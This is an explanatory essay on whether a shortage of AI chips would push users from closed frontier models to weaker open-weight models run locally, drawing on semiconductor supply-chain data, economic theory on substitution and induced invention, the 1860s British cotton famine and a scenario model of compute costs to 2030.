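# Would a chip supply shock shift AI use from frontier models to weaker, locally run ones?

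## The question and the background it needs

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI train and run frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, in data centres. They use chips built mainly for AI, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series or Google's TPUs. Only a few firms can make the parts of these chips, and two stages of production happen mostly in Taiwan. A supply shock, meaning a sudden and lasting fall in the supply of the chips or their parts, would therefore affect nearly everyone who sells access to a frontier model. How users would respond is much less clear.

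One prediction is that in a chip shortage, AI users would fall back on weaker models that they can run themselves. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) so that anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. The smaller ones fit on commodity hardware such as gaming graphics cards, workstations, laptops and phones. A closed model is available only through a service run by its developer or a partner, where the company can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but nobody can recall a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. The worry is that a shortage would move people from monitored services to models that have had less safety testing.

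Written out, the prediction is a chain of four steps:

1. A shock cuts the supply of advanced AI chips.
2. Frontier services become scarce or dear.
3. Users move to open-weight models on commodity hardware.
4. Those models are less safe than the ones they replace.

Each of the four steps can fail. A cut in new chips leaves the old ones running, so frontier services might stay roughly their present size, and the firms that already own the most chips might end up stronger. If prices do rise, users can pay them, use AI less, or switch to a cheaper closed model from the same company. The ordinary machines needed to run models locally also contain memory and processors, which may be scarce too. A model with less safety testing may still do less harm because it is less capable. If each step had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, all four would hold about 24% of the time. No severe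 cut has happened yet, so the evidence on every step is indirect.

People often call the models at the end of this chain cruder, which here means less capable than the frontier models of the same date. A cruder model can still easily beat the frontier model of a year or two earlier, so researchers often measure the gap as a capability lag, in months. The lag can also be quite small. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) puts the best Chinese models only a few months behind their American competitors. The chain needs separate evidence on whether cruder models are also less safe.

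### From design to finished chip

Nvidia, the best-known designer of AI chips, relies on a foundry to manufacture them. A foundry is a company that makes chips from other firms' designs, printing the circuits onto silicon wafers in a step called fabrication. TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, fabricates nearly all of the most powerful AI chips.

Other firms make the memory. An AI processor spends much of its time fetching parameters, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor. Packaging then joins the pieces and seals them into a usable part, which can't be made if any piece is missing. One of Nvidia's Blackwell packages holds two large compute dies and eight stacks of HBM, according to I-Connect007, and a TSMC process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) connects them.

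Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected the market shares at each step:

| Step | Who holds it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three firms | 74% |
| Lithography machines for leading-edge chips | ASML | 100% |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Plants in Taiwan | 92% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | All of it; about 57% for the largest |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% |

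The fabrication figure dates from 2021, before TSMC's Arizona plant opened, so the true share is probably somewhat lower now. It is still very high, and packaging is also done in Taiwan.

Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* notes that chips made at TSMC's Arizona site have had to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. While that remains true, the site offers little protection against a blockade. Its first plant is making chips and contributing to profits, and *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that equipment was due to go into the second in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027. Michigan Public (2025) mentions a target of making about a fifth of the world's most advanced chips in Arizona by 2030.

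Moving chip packaging to the United States is slow. Domino Theory's *Advanced Packaging Is the Latest AI Bottleneck* attributes the delay to technical complexity and cultural differences. Amkor, an American packaging firm, is building a plant in Arizona that I-Connect007 expected to open in 2027 or 2028. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026) describes an agreement to expand advanced packaging there. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought meaningful American independence from Taiwan unlikely before 2030.

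A shock would also hit a market with no spare capacity. Domino Theory's *Taiwanese Packaging Ecosystem Adjusts to AI Boom* put the gap between supply and demand for CoWoS at about 20% in June 2026. In earnings calls quoted by Stratechery, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all said they could use more computing capacity than they had. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said a new fabrication plant takes two to three years to build, and that the $52–56 billion the company planned to invest in 2026 would add almost nothing to that year's output.

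Akimitsu uses a standard result about costs to explain why a shock should be defined by quantity and not by price. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, p the price of some input and x the amount of that input in each unit. The input's share of cost is θ = px/C, and a small percentage rise in its price raises the product's cost by θ times that percentage. Gallium, a metal that chipmakers need in tiny amounts, has a θ close to zero. If an input makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost and its price doubles, the chip costs only 0.1% more. But if the input is unavailable, the chip can't be made at any price. For inputs of this kind, the price of the finished product may never rise enough to warn of a shortage.

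### Training and inference

Training creates a model by adjusting its parameters on a huge body of text. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Both use the same kind of chip but in very different amounts, and the prediction about local use depends on that difference.

A rough calculation gives the scale. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, the unit of text a model reads or writes. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

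6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

A data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 2,850 years to do this, while a cluster of 25,000 such chips would take about six weeks.

Inference takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10¹¹ for this model, and doesn't require processing the 15 trillion training tokens again. The main requirement is enough memory to hold the parameters. At one byte each, they take up 400 gigabytes, which fits on eight chips with 80 gigabytes apiece, so a model that took 25,000 chips to train can run on eight. Smaller models, or models stored with fewer bits per parameter, need much less memory.

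The comparison slightly understates how many chips inference needs, because eight chips can serve only a limited number of people at once. A company with hundreds of millions of users needs many copies of its model, so inference can take up a large part of its chips. In a shortage, the company would have to choose between serving customers and training the next model, a choice that a single user with a downloaded model doesn't face.

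After a chip supply shock, people could keep running the open-weight models they had already downloaded for as long as their machines worked, because a trained model is a file. But the shock could slow the arrival of better open-weight models.

### Three senses of "locally buildable"

Discussions of this subject often describe weaker models as something people could build locally, and the phrase covers three quite different abilities.

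The easiest option is to run a model locally, which means downloading its parameters and doing inference on one's own machine. This requires open weights and enough memory. The four-step chain requires no more than this.

Adapting a model locally means continuing its training on the user's own data, usually to improve it at a narrow task. This takes more memory than inference, but a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original. It matters for safety because it can also weaken the model's trained refusals.

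Training a model from scratch on locally made chips is far harder because it needs a local chip industry. China has come closest to doing this outside the Taiwanese supply chain. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick reported in August 2025 that China's domestic chips still lagged in performance and were hard to produce in quantity without advanced lithography machines, which the United States also keeps from China. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for strong open-weight models, had to delay a release because it lacked computing power.

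A laptop can run a good model only because somebody trained that model on a large cluster, so local use doesn't show that AI development could survive without advanced chips. The difficulty of training also doesn't mean that a shortage would keep AI out of people's hands. In a long shortage, local users would probably keep the models they have, but fewer new open-weight models would be released.

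Open weights do not imply local use either. Many companies offer hosted use, which means they run open-weight models in data centres for a fee. Akimitsu found that Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many such hosts. OpenRouter is only one platform, and the share may differ elsewhere, but none of that activity ran on the users' own machines. A user who switches from a closed frontier model to a hosted open-weight one still depends on data-centre chips, though perhaps on fewer or older ones.

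### Four kinds of shock

Nobody has observed a full chip supply shock, so the evidence comes from scenarios and smaller disruptions. These differ widely in what supply they cut and whom they affect first.

The shock most people have in mind is the loss of chip fabrication in Taiwan through a blockade, a war or a disaster. It would first hit the companies waiting for new AI chips, which are the large cloud firms and the developers that rent from them. Makers of ordinary devices would be hit soon after. Taiwan News reports that American officials briefed executives from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, which supply processors for phones and personal computers, on the danger of a blockade. This is a problem for the prediction, because the shock that most plainly cuts off frontier chips would also cut off much of the hardware that people are supposed to switch to. A disruption to packaging alone would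 fit the prediction better. According to I-Connect007, some Nvidia chips, such as the RTX Pro 6000, do not need CoWoS packaging, so cards of that type could stay on sale while the data-centre chips ran out.

A memory shortage has almost the opposite effect, and one is under way. The market-research firm IDC (2025) described the allocation of memory wafers as a "zero-sum game", in which each wafer that goes into HBM for an Nvidia processor is lost to a phone or a laptop. IDC expected output of DRAM, the main type of working memory, to grow 16% in 2026, so supply has not yet fallen but is growing too slowly to meet demand. The shortage has affected buyers of cheap devices first. Smartphone shipments fell a record 22% in the third quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could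 be up to 30% more*, cites a forecast that they will fall a further 12.6% in 2027, and Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*, cites a forecast of an 11.2% fall for personal computers.

Memory is a much larger share of the cost of a cheap laptop than gallium is of a chip, so in this case the harm comes from higher prices, and Hunt describes affordable machines disappearing from the market. Hively (2026), in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, reports that prices have also soared for graphics cards, the usual choice for running models at home. This kind of shortage makes local use harder while AI data centres keep buying.

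Export controls cut the chip supply to one country and leave it intact elsewhere. The American controls on advanced chips affect Chinese developers first, and users in other countries may notice nothing. These controls are valuable evidence because they are a real, long-running restriction, but the restriction is incomplete. Smugglers have brought chips into China, and by early 2026 the US government was moving to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 processor there. The controls also affect what developers do more than what users do, and those developers include the makers of many of the open-weight models that users elsewhere would switch to.

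The last kind involves no shortage of chips. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, and that its other models would stay available. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that Fable 5 came back on June 30, and Mythos 5 only for selected American organisations.

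The customers of those two models were the first to lose out, within hours. This is useful for studying the chain because a frontier service vanished while commodity hardware remained as available as before, so users were responding only to the loss of the model. But the loss lasted less than three weeks, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. Users who expect a model to return soon, and have a decent closed substitute in the meantime, have little reason to buy a graphics card.

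## Economic theory: what buyers do when chips become scarce

The third step of the chain, in which users move to open-weight models, depends on how readily buyers accept one product in place of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). For two products with quantities x₁ and x₂ and prices p₁ and p₂:

σ = (percentage change in x₁/x₂) ÷ (percentage change in p₂/p₁)

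If closed models become 1% more expensive relative to open-weight ones, their use falls by σ% relative to that of open-weight ones. At σ = 0.5 buyers hardly react, and at σ = 5 many switch. Buyers spend a smaller share of their money on whatever became more expensive if σ is above 1, and a larger share if σ is below 1, because then they can't easily replace it.

Nobody has a good estimate of σ between closed and open-weight models, but buyers clearly didn't treat the two as interchangeable in 2025. Using OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure records, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open-weight models cost 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Yet Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models processed about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter. Open-weight models had overtaken closed ones there by July 2026, though it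 is hard to tell how much of the shift was due to price and how much to the models getting better.

Estimates of how total use responds to price also disagree. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds that models priced 10% lower get only 0.5–0.7% more usage. That comparison probably understates the response, because the more expensive models are mostly also the better ones. Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run price elasticity just above one, meaning that a 1% price rise cuts use by slightly more than 1%. Their estimate is preliminary and comes from a period of falling prices, so buyers might react differently if prices suddenly tripled.

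Some users can also switch more easily than others. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once, so they may only need to change a setting. But Demirer and colleagues report that most firms concentrate on a single model.

### Where scarcity steers invention

A long shortage would also change what people invent. John Hicks suggested in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when an input to production becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. By that reasoning, a chip shortage would lead to AI that needs fewer chips. Acemoglu showed in *Directed Technical Change* (2002) that scarcity can instead push invention towards making better use of whatever is plentiful.

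Two effects influence which machines firms invent. Products made with the scarce input sell at high prices, which makes machines for that input valuable (the price effect). But producers use more of the plentiful input, so machines for it have more potential buyers (the market size effect). The elasticity of substitution between the two inputs determines which effect is stronger.

Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, tested this theory on a real shortage, and Hanlon's 2013 draft gives the long-run results compactly. Let Z be the supply of the plentiful input relative to the scarce one, N the relative level of technology for using it, and c its relative price. Then:

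N = Z^(σ−1) and c = Z^(σ−2)

Before inventors have had time to respond, N stays at its old level and the relative price simply falls, to Z^(−1/σ). If all three quantities start at 1 and Z doubles, the results are:

| σ | Relative price at first | Relative technology, long run | Relative price, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

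Inventors work on the input that draws more spending. That is the scarce input when σ is below 1, as Hicks expected, and the plentiful one when σ is above 1. When σ is above 2, they improve the plentiful input so much that its relative price ends up higher than before it became plentiful, which Acemoglu calls strong induced bias.

Two elasticities matter for AI. The first is between advanced chips and the other inputs developers use to build it. Engineers' time and older processors can't quickly replace advanced chips, so this σ is probably below 1 in the short run. If so, a shortage would encourage chip-saving methods, like those Chinese developers have worked on under export controls. Krusell, Olovsson and Hassler (2021) built a theory of such input-saving invention and applied it to fossil fuel in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*.

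The second elasticity is between closed and open-weight models. If they are close substitutes, a shortage that does not affect commodity hardware would draw inventors towards software that improves how open-weight models run on that hardware. Chip-saving methods would also help local users, but they would let the companies with the most chips do more with each one, so neither kind of invention would necessarily narrow the capability lag.

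### Britain's cotton shortage

Soon after the American Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the ports of the South. Britain imported all its cotton, with 77% coming from the South and 17% from India in 1860. The blockade led British mills to turn to Indian cotton, which was worse. Its fibres were short, its small seeds clung to them, and middlemen added dirt and salt water to the bales for weight. Hanlon estimates that the mills wasted about 22% of the Indian cotton they used, compared with 9.6% of other cotton.

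Hanlon collected British patents for 1855–1876 from about 1,500 printed pages and sorted the machines for preparing and spinning fibre into 22 groups. Three groups dealt with the faults of Indian cotton: gins, which remove seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean the fibre; and carding machines for removing dirt. If the war had increased textile invention in general, patents in the other 19 groups should have risen too.

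The three groups' share of the patents rose from around 4–6% before the war to more than 15% during it, then fell back to 6% by 1867. Hanlon's regression implies that patents for these machines roughly tripled relative to the rest. To test whether this was chance, Hanlon repeated the calculation for all 1,540 ways of choosing three groups out of 22, and almost none gave so large a rise. Patents for combing machines, which wasted the most cotton, showed no strong response, so inventors were not trying to save cotton of every kind.

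The easy changes came first. During the war, Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker, took 53 orders to alter at least 1,085 existing carding machines. It had made no gins just before the war, but then made four successive designs in four years. By 1866–68, the waste from Indian cotton had fallen to between 15.5% and 17.9%.

The price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton fell sharply at first, as the theory predicts before new technology arrives. It began to recover in October 1862 and was back at its pre-war level in 1863, even though India's share of British imports had risen to 74%. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had also become more plentiful relative to American cotton, but inventors paid them little attention, and their relative prices stayed low. This comparison is probably the best evidence that the new machines caused the recovery in Indian cotton's price.

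The recovery began before patents peaked. Hanlon replies that inventors had already filed many designs by then, and that merchants could store cotton for up to a year in anticipation of more designs. Learning by doing is a rival explanation that is harder to rule out, since machine makers may have improved their designs simply because they were building more machines for Indian cotton. The study also can't test the threshold of 2 precisely. Douglas Irwin had earlier estimated σ between the two cottons at 1.96, while Hanlon's estimate was above 5.5 but had a wide margin of error.

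### How far the analogy holds

As in the prediction about AI, a conflict cut off a superior input that came mostly from one region, and users switched to an inferior one that soon improved. British cotton output still fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked short hours. Even when a close substitute is available, much of the first response to a shortage may be to do less work.

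The largest difference is that Indian cotton didn't depend on American cotton. The blockade made American cotton scarce but left Indian growers free to expand. Many chip shocks would also affect commodity hardware, so the cotton case is mainly a guide to shocks that wouldn't, such as a failure in advanced packaging.

British engineers improved Indian cotton by building a better gin, which required no American cotton. Developers can likewise improve inference software without the missing chips, and might do so faster than engineers can build a new gin. Training new open-weight models does require those chips, so the analogy works better for getting more out of existing models than for making new ones.

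Some people in Britain also expected the end of slavery to reduce American cotton supply for a long time, which made investing in machines for Indian cotton look sensible. If AI users expect new chip plants within two or three years, they have less reason to rebuild their systems around weaker models. Britain's shift to Indian cotton was temporary, and India's share of British cotton imports had returned to its pre-war level by the late 1870s.

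### One shock and two kinds of buyer

A made-up example shows why a rise in the price of computing can push buyers in either direction. Suppose a task costs $10 on a closed model, of which $4 pays for computing, and $1 on a hosted open-weight model, of which $0.80 pays for computing. The ten-to-one price ratio fits what Demirer and colleagues found, but the computing shares are assumptions. The price of computing then triples, and both sellers pass on the full increase:

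| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-model task | $10.00 | $18.00 |
| Open-model task | $1.00 | $2.60 |
| Price ratio | 10 | 6.9 |
| Price gap | $9.00 | $15.40 |

The open-weight model's price rises by 160% and the closed model's by 80%, because computing is a larger share of the open-weight model's cost. The closed model becomes relatively cheaper, even though its price rises by $8. The result depends heavily on the assumed shares. If computing had made up $9 of the closed model's original cost, its price would have risen to $28, and the ratio of its price to the open-weight model's would have risen to 10.8.

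Buyers who compare ratios would now shift towards the closed model. This is a version of the Alchian-Allen effect, named after two economists who argued that adding the same cost to two grades of a product raises the relative consumption of the better one. Borcherding and Silberberg illustrate it with apples in *Shipping the Good Apples Out*. Suppose a good apple costs 10 cents where it grows and a poor one 5 cents, so one good apple costs as much as two poor ones. Shipping either kind east adds 5 cents, which raises the prices to 15 and 10 cents. A good apple then costs only as much as one and a half poor ones, so people in the east eat a higher proportion of good apples.

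The effect doesn't follow from the law of demand alone, because buyers can also turn to some third product. Borcherding and Silberberg derive the condition. Let x₁ and x₂ be the quantities of the better and the poorer grade, p₁ and p₂ their prices, and t the added cost. Let εᵢⱼ be the percentage change in demand for good i when the price of good j rises by 1%, with everything else the buyer could purchase as good 3:

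∂(x₁/x₂)/∂t = (x₁/x₂) × [(ε₁₁ − ε₂₁)(1/p₁ − 1/p₂) + (ε₂₃ − ε₁₃)/p₂]

The first product in the brackets is positive whenever the two grades are substitutes and the better one is more expensive. The second can be positive or negative, but the first outweighs it if the grades are close enough substitutes. For AI, good 3 includes doing the work by hand. If people can easily do the cheap model's tasks themselves, ε₂₃ is large and the shift towards the closed model is stronger, because users stop using AI for those tasks first. The shift is weaker if the closed model's tasks are the ones users can hand back to human staff.

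In the AI example the added cost is also unequal, at $8 for the closed task and $1.60 for the other. *Shipping the Good Apples Out?* (Hummels and Skiba, 2003) models this by making the added cost proportional to the product's price raised to a power β. The effect is at full strength when β = 0, where the added cost is the same for both products, and disappears when β = 1, where it is proportional to price. The closed task costs ten times as much and bears five times the added cost, so β is about 0.7 and the effect is fairly weak. An equal charge of $1.60 on both tasks would have cut the price ratio to about 4.5.

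Hummels and Skiba also tested the effect on 1994 trade data covering more than 5,000 categories of goods. When shipping costs doubled, the average price of the goods shipped, excluding freight, rose by 80–141%, which they attribute to a shift towards better grades. They note that income effects can undo this result. That is the main difficulty in applying it to AI, because buyers who can't spend more when prices rise have in effect become poorer.

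Before the shock, a hypothetical firm with 100 tasks a month and a fixed budget of $1,000 could run all of them on the closed model. After the shock, the same budget covers only 55 closed-model tasks. If the firm still has to complete all 100, it can afford to run 48 on the closed model and must move 52 to the open-weight one. The gap between the two models' prices matters more to this firm than their ratio, because each task it moves saves $15.40. It therefore shifts towards the open-weight model, even though it faces the same prices as the buyers who shift towards the closed one.

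Which behaviour is more common depends on who the buyers are. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes independent developers and small teams as very sensitive to price, consumer chat services as moderately sensitive, and business software as much less so. This classification is based more on reasoning about each group than on measurement, but it seems plausible. If so, large firms would mostly pay the higher prices, and small developers would be the most likely to switch to weaker, local models. If price-insensitive buyers became a larger share of the market, prices would also rise more in a shortage, because few of those buyers would cut back.

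asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes a later version of the study by Demirer and colleagues, which found that firms upgraded to more capable models as prices fell during 2025. Firms might switch back to weaker models if prices rose. But better models also came out throughout the year, so falling prices may not explain all of the upgrading. A firm that has built a product around a strong model may also resist switching back.

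### Quotas instead of prices

AI companies can also respond to a shortage by limiting use, as some did in 2026. Suppose the closed developer keeps its price at $10 but allows the firm only 50 tasks a month. The firm now has $500 unspent and 50 tasks it still needs done. It might have paid $18 a task, but it can't buy more at any price. Quotas can therefore drive away wealthy buyers who would have paid higher prices to stay, and those buyers have money to spend on alternatives, including their own hardware.

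A quota's effect also depends on whether it limits requests or computing. A limit on requests encourages people to use the best model for each one. A limit on computing encourages them to use models that need less of it, since in the example one closed-model task uses as much computing as five open-model tasks. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes subscriptions with a monthly budget of "compute points" that customers can spend across many models. A subscriber who is running short can switch to a smaller model within the same service, where the company can still monitor their use.

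Trade quotas are roughly comparable to a limit on the number of chips. Hummels and Skiba report that most studies found that import quality rose in the first years after a quota began, but that the rise did not last.

### Users who already own their machines

The worked example assumes that open-weight models are hosted, so their computing cost triples too. But someone who already owns a suitable graphics card pays mainly for electricity. If a local task costs that person $0.25 both before and after the shock, the price of closed use rises from 40 to 72 times that of local use, and the gap grows from $9.75 to $17.75. Both changes favour local use, and the Alchian-Allen effect no longer works against it.

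Owners give up some money by keeping a machine during a shortage, because they could sell it for more than usual. The number of such machines is also limited, and newcomers have to pay the higher price. Casey (2017) models energy use similarly: each installed machine needs a fixed amount of energy, and better technology arrives only in the next generation of machines. Local AI is more flexible, because an owner can run a more efficient model on an old graphics card, much as mill owners had their old carding machines altered.

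Companies that own large data centres benefit in the same way, on a far greater scale. The chips they have already bought don't become more expensive when the price of new ones triples. If scarcity raises the market price of a closed-model task from $10 to $18, such a company can keep most of the extra $8 as profit. It could also keep charging $10 and take customers from rivals that have to rent their computing.

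## Scenario models of a long shortage

*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026), by a supercomputing researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, contains the most detailed model of a long shortage. The model starts from the advantage of firms that already own their chips and projects the cost of training and running AI models, including a scenario in which memory stays expensive until 2030. The projections are mostly about prices and investment, but they also indicate fairly clearly where cheap open-weight models would run.

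### Why memory sets the cost of inference

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory, along with stored results from the conversation so far (the KV cache). GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, has 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion of them for any one token. At one byte each, those take up 40 gigabytes. Nvidia's older H100 chip can read 3.35 terabytes a second. Even if one H100 could hold the whole model, it could read those 40 gigabytes at most 84 times a second, and a faster processor wouldn't raise that limit.

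Data centres ease the limit by using each read for several customers' requests at once. The limit also matters less when a model takes in a long prompt, because the processor does more work per byte. Matsuoka applies the argument only to busy chips that are generating text.

Matsuoka therefore measures cost in dollars per petabyte (a million gigabytes) read from memory:

cost per petabyte = [Pk/(8760T) + (W/1000) × PUE × c + o] ÷ (3.6 × B × η)

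The numerator is the cost of running one chip for an hour. P is the chip's price, and k, set at 1.5, adds the cost of the networking and building around it. The formula spreads the purchase over T = 4 years of 8,760 hours each. W is the chip's power draw in watts, PUE (1.3) allows for cooling and other overheads, and c is the price of electricity, $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. The last term, o, is $0.25 an hour for staff and maintenance. The denominator is the number of petabytes the chip reads in that hour, where B is its memory bandwidth in terabytes a second and η is the fraction of that bandwidth the chip achieves in practice.

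Once a company has paid off a chip, the purchase term disappears. Matsuoka's 2026 figures compare a new Nvidia GB300, bought for $55,000, with a paid-off H100:

| Per chip, per hour | New GB300 | Paid-off H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $2.35 | $0 |
| Electricity | $0.15 | $0.07 |
| Staff and maintenance | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Total | $2.75 | $0.32 |
| Petabytes read | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| Cost per petabyte | $0.174 | $0.054 |

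The new chip reads 2.6 times as much data per hour as the old one but costs 8.5 times as much per hour, so each petabyte costs 3.2 times as much to read. The ratio depends on the figure for staff and maintenance, which make up 77% of the old chip's cost. If they came to $0.50 an hour for both chips, the ratio would fall to 2.0.

Newcomers don't catch up later either. Matsuoka projects that the gap will narrow to 1.9 in 2027, when Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive, and then widen to about 3 by 2029. By then the established firms will have paid off their B200 chips, which can read a petabyte for $0.022.

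### The shortage branch

Contract prices for DRAM rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and memory now accounts for roughly 40–50% of the cost of an AI chip's parts. In Matsuoka's base branch, memory prices return to normal from 2028. In the shortage branch, they stay high until 2030, as SK Hynix's leadership has warned they might. A new chip in 2029 then costs $86,000 instead of $64,000, and by the formula a petabyte costs about $0.093 instead of $0.072.

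Old chips also stay in service longer. Most data centres have a limited supply of electricity, so each old chip uses power that a new one could have. Replacing it pays when:

β_new × (p − c_new) > β_old × (p − c_old)

Here β is the amount of data a chip reads per watt, p is the market price of a petabyte, c_new is the full cost on the new chip and c_old is the running cost on the old one. A Rubin chip reads about 2.2 times as much data per watt as an H100. With normal memory prices, replacing an H100 is profitable once p exceeds roughly $0.11. In the shortage branch, a chip costs $78,000 in 2028, which raises that threshold to about $0.15, so owners would keep running H100s they would otherwise scrap.

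Training also costs more in this branch. Matsuoka starts from $1.5 billion for a frontier model in 2026 and assumes that developers want 2.5 times as much computing each year as the year before. If computing costs fall only 10% a year because memory is expensive, a run in 2030 costs 1.5 × (2.5 × 0.9)⁴, or about $38 billion. In the base branch, computing costs fall 25% a year and the run costs about $18 billion.

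The cost of matching an earlier frontier model's capabilities falls over the same years, from $40 million to about $5 million. Developers would do this by further training an existing open-weight model, partly through distillation (training it on a stronger model's outputs). If a chip shortage stalled frontier training, these cheaper models might catch up with the last frontier models and then stop improving too.

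A blockade of Taiwan would make chips unavailable, rather than just expensive as in the scenarios above. Matsuoka uses only one construction path, in which the world's installed AI capacity still grows about 2.6-fold by 2029.

### Old data centres or home machines

If Matsuoka's cost figures are right, the cheapest place to run a modest open-weight model in a shortage is usually a data centre with old chips. A home machine costs more mainly because it is idle most of the day. Matsuoka cites a study in which a million output tokens cost between $0.21 and $15.25 on identical H100s, depending largely on how busy the chips were.

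Suppose a home machine costs $4,000, draws 200 watts and can read 0.3 terabytes a second, but achieves only 60% of that speed in practice. With electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, running it day and night for four years would cost about $0.22 per petabyte read. Using it for only two hours a day would raise that to about $2.16, or 40 times the cost on a paid-off H100. Someone who already owned the machine would pay only for electricity, about $0.05 per petabyte, which is roughly the same as on the H100. The data centre would still be cheaper per token, because it can share each read among many customers.

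Memory size limits the old chips too. A model like GLM-5.2 takes up about 750 gigabytes, so it needs ten H100s or three GB300s. Matsuoka expects old chips to do best with models of up to 100–200 gigabytes. Most open-weight models that are good enough for routine work fit within that range once compressed.

Matsuoka expects companies to run more models on their own premises, using anything from a single desktop box to full racks. The motives are privacy, tighter AI budgets and, outside the United States, distrust of American providers, none of which depends on a chip shortage.

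Low running costs don't guarantee cheap models, because owners don't have to rent out old chips at cost. Matsuoka sets the price of routine inference at 30% above the running cost of old chips, or about $0.07 per petabyte, which makes sense only if data centres have spare capacity. Matsuoka's figure for closed models that hold their price is $0.40 per petabyte. An owner whose chips were all busy would earn nearly six times as much per petabyte from closed-model customers, and would presumably serve them first.

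One large deal in 2026 fits this reading. xAI leased its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 200,000 AI chips, to Anthropic, which develops closed frontier models, for about $1.25 billion a month. That is up to $8.60 per chip-hour, about three times what Matsuoka's formula gives for owning and running a new GB300. The lease may include other services, but the price is far above running costs.

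### Five scenarios

Matsuoka sums up the possibilities for 2026–2030 in five scenarios:

| Scenario | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating Landlord Oligopoly | 25% | Owners of paid-off data centres set the price of routine AI, and closed developers rent from them |
| Commoditization Crash | 25% | Cheap models and local use drain demand from data centres as new memory plants open |
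| Jevons Absorption | 20% | Demand grows at least 2.5-fold a year and fills all the new capacity |
| System-Layer Re-differentiation | 18% | Cheap models do routine work, and closed models keep high prices for hard tasks |
| Geopolitical Bifurcation | 12% | Export controls extend to model weights, and much of the world settles on Chinese open-weight models |

The probabilities are Matsuoka's own judgement, not outputs of the model. Matsuoka raised the probability of the crash from 15% to 30% over several drafts, then lowered it to 25%, partly in response to comments from ChatGPT. Matsuoka also built the model and wrote the drafts with Anthropic's Claude, and points out that the paper assesses the prospects of both assistants' makers. The last of the five scenarios overlaps with several of the others.

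Local use is central only in the crash scenario, which happens after new factories have made memory plentiful again. In the landlord scenario, the closest to a continuing shortage, people get cheap AI from somebody else's data centre. This counts against the prediction that a shortage would lead people to run AI at home, but only for a shortage as mild as the one Matsuoka assumes.

### How long it would take to replace Taiwan's output

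A war over Taiwan would remove far more supply. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives two estimates of how long the loss would last. In one, other firms take 20 months to catch up with TSMC. In the other, world production of microprocessors falls to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years."

Neither estimate is well supported. The post attributes the 20-month figure to a report that its text doesn't name, and gives no method. Building a new plant takes longer than 20 months, so the recovery would probably have to come from plants already running or nearly finished.

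The 15-year figure dates from a discussion in 2022. The argument was that new plants would take years to build, and that their staff would then have to relearn methods known mainly to engineers in Taiwan. At the time, TSMC's Arizona plant wasn't yet producing chips. The figure also covers all microprocessors, most of which are unrelated to AI.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives the length of the shortage only as "years", but it gives better reasons. Samsung and Intel would have no free capacity. Engineers would have to adapt each chip design to a different manufacturing process, and a plant needs time before most of the chips it makes are usable. AI developers would also bid against Apple and other buyers for the remaining plants' output. Tom's Hardware reports one expert's warning that a single well-placed missile could make new iPhones unobtainable for three years.

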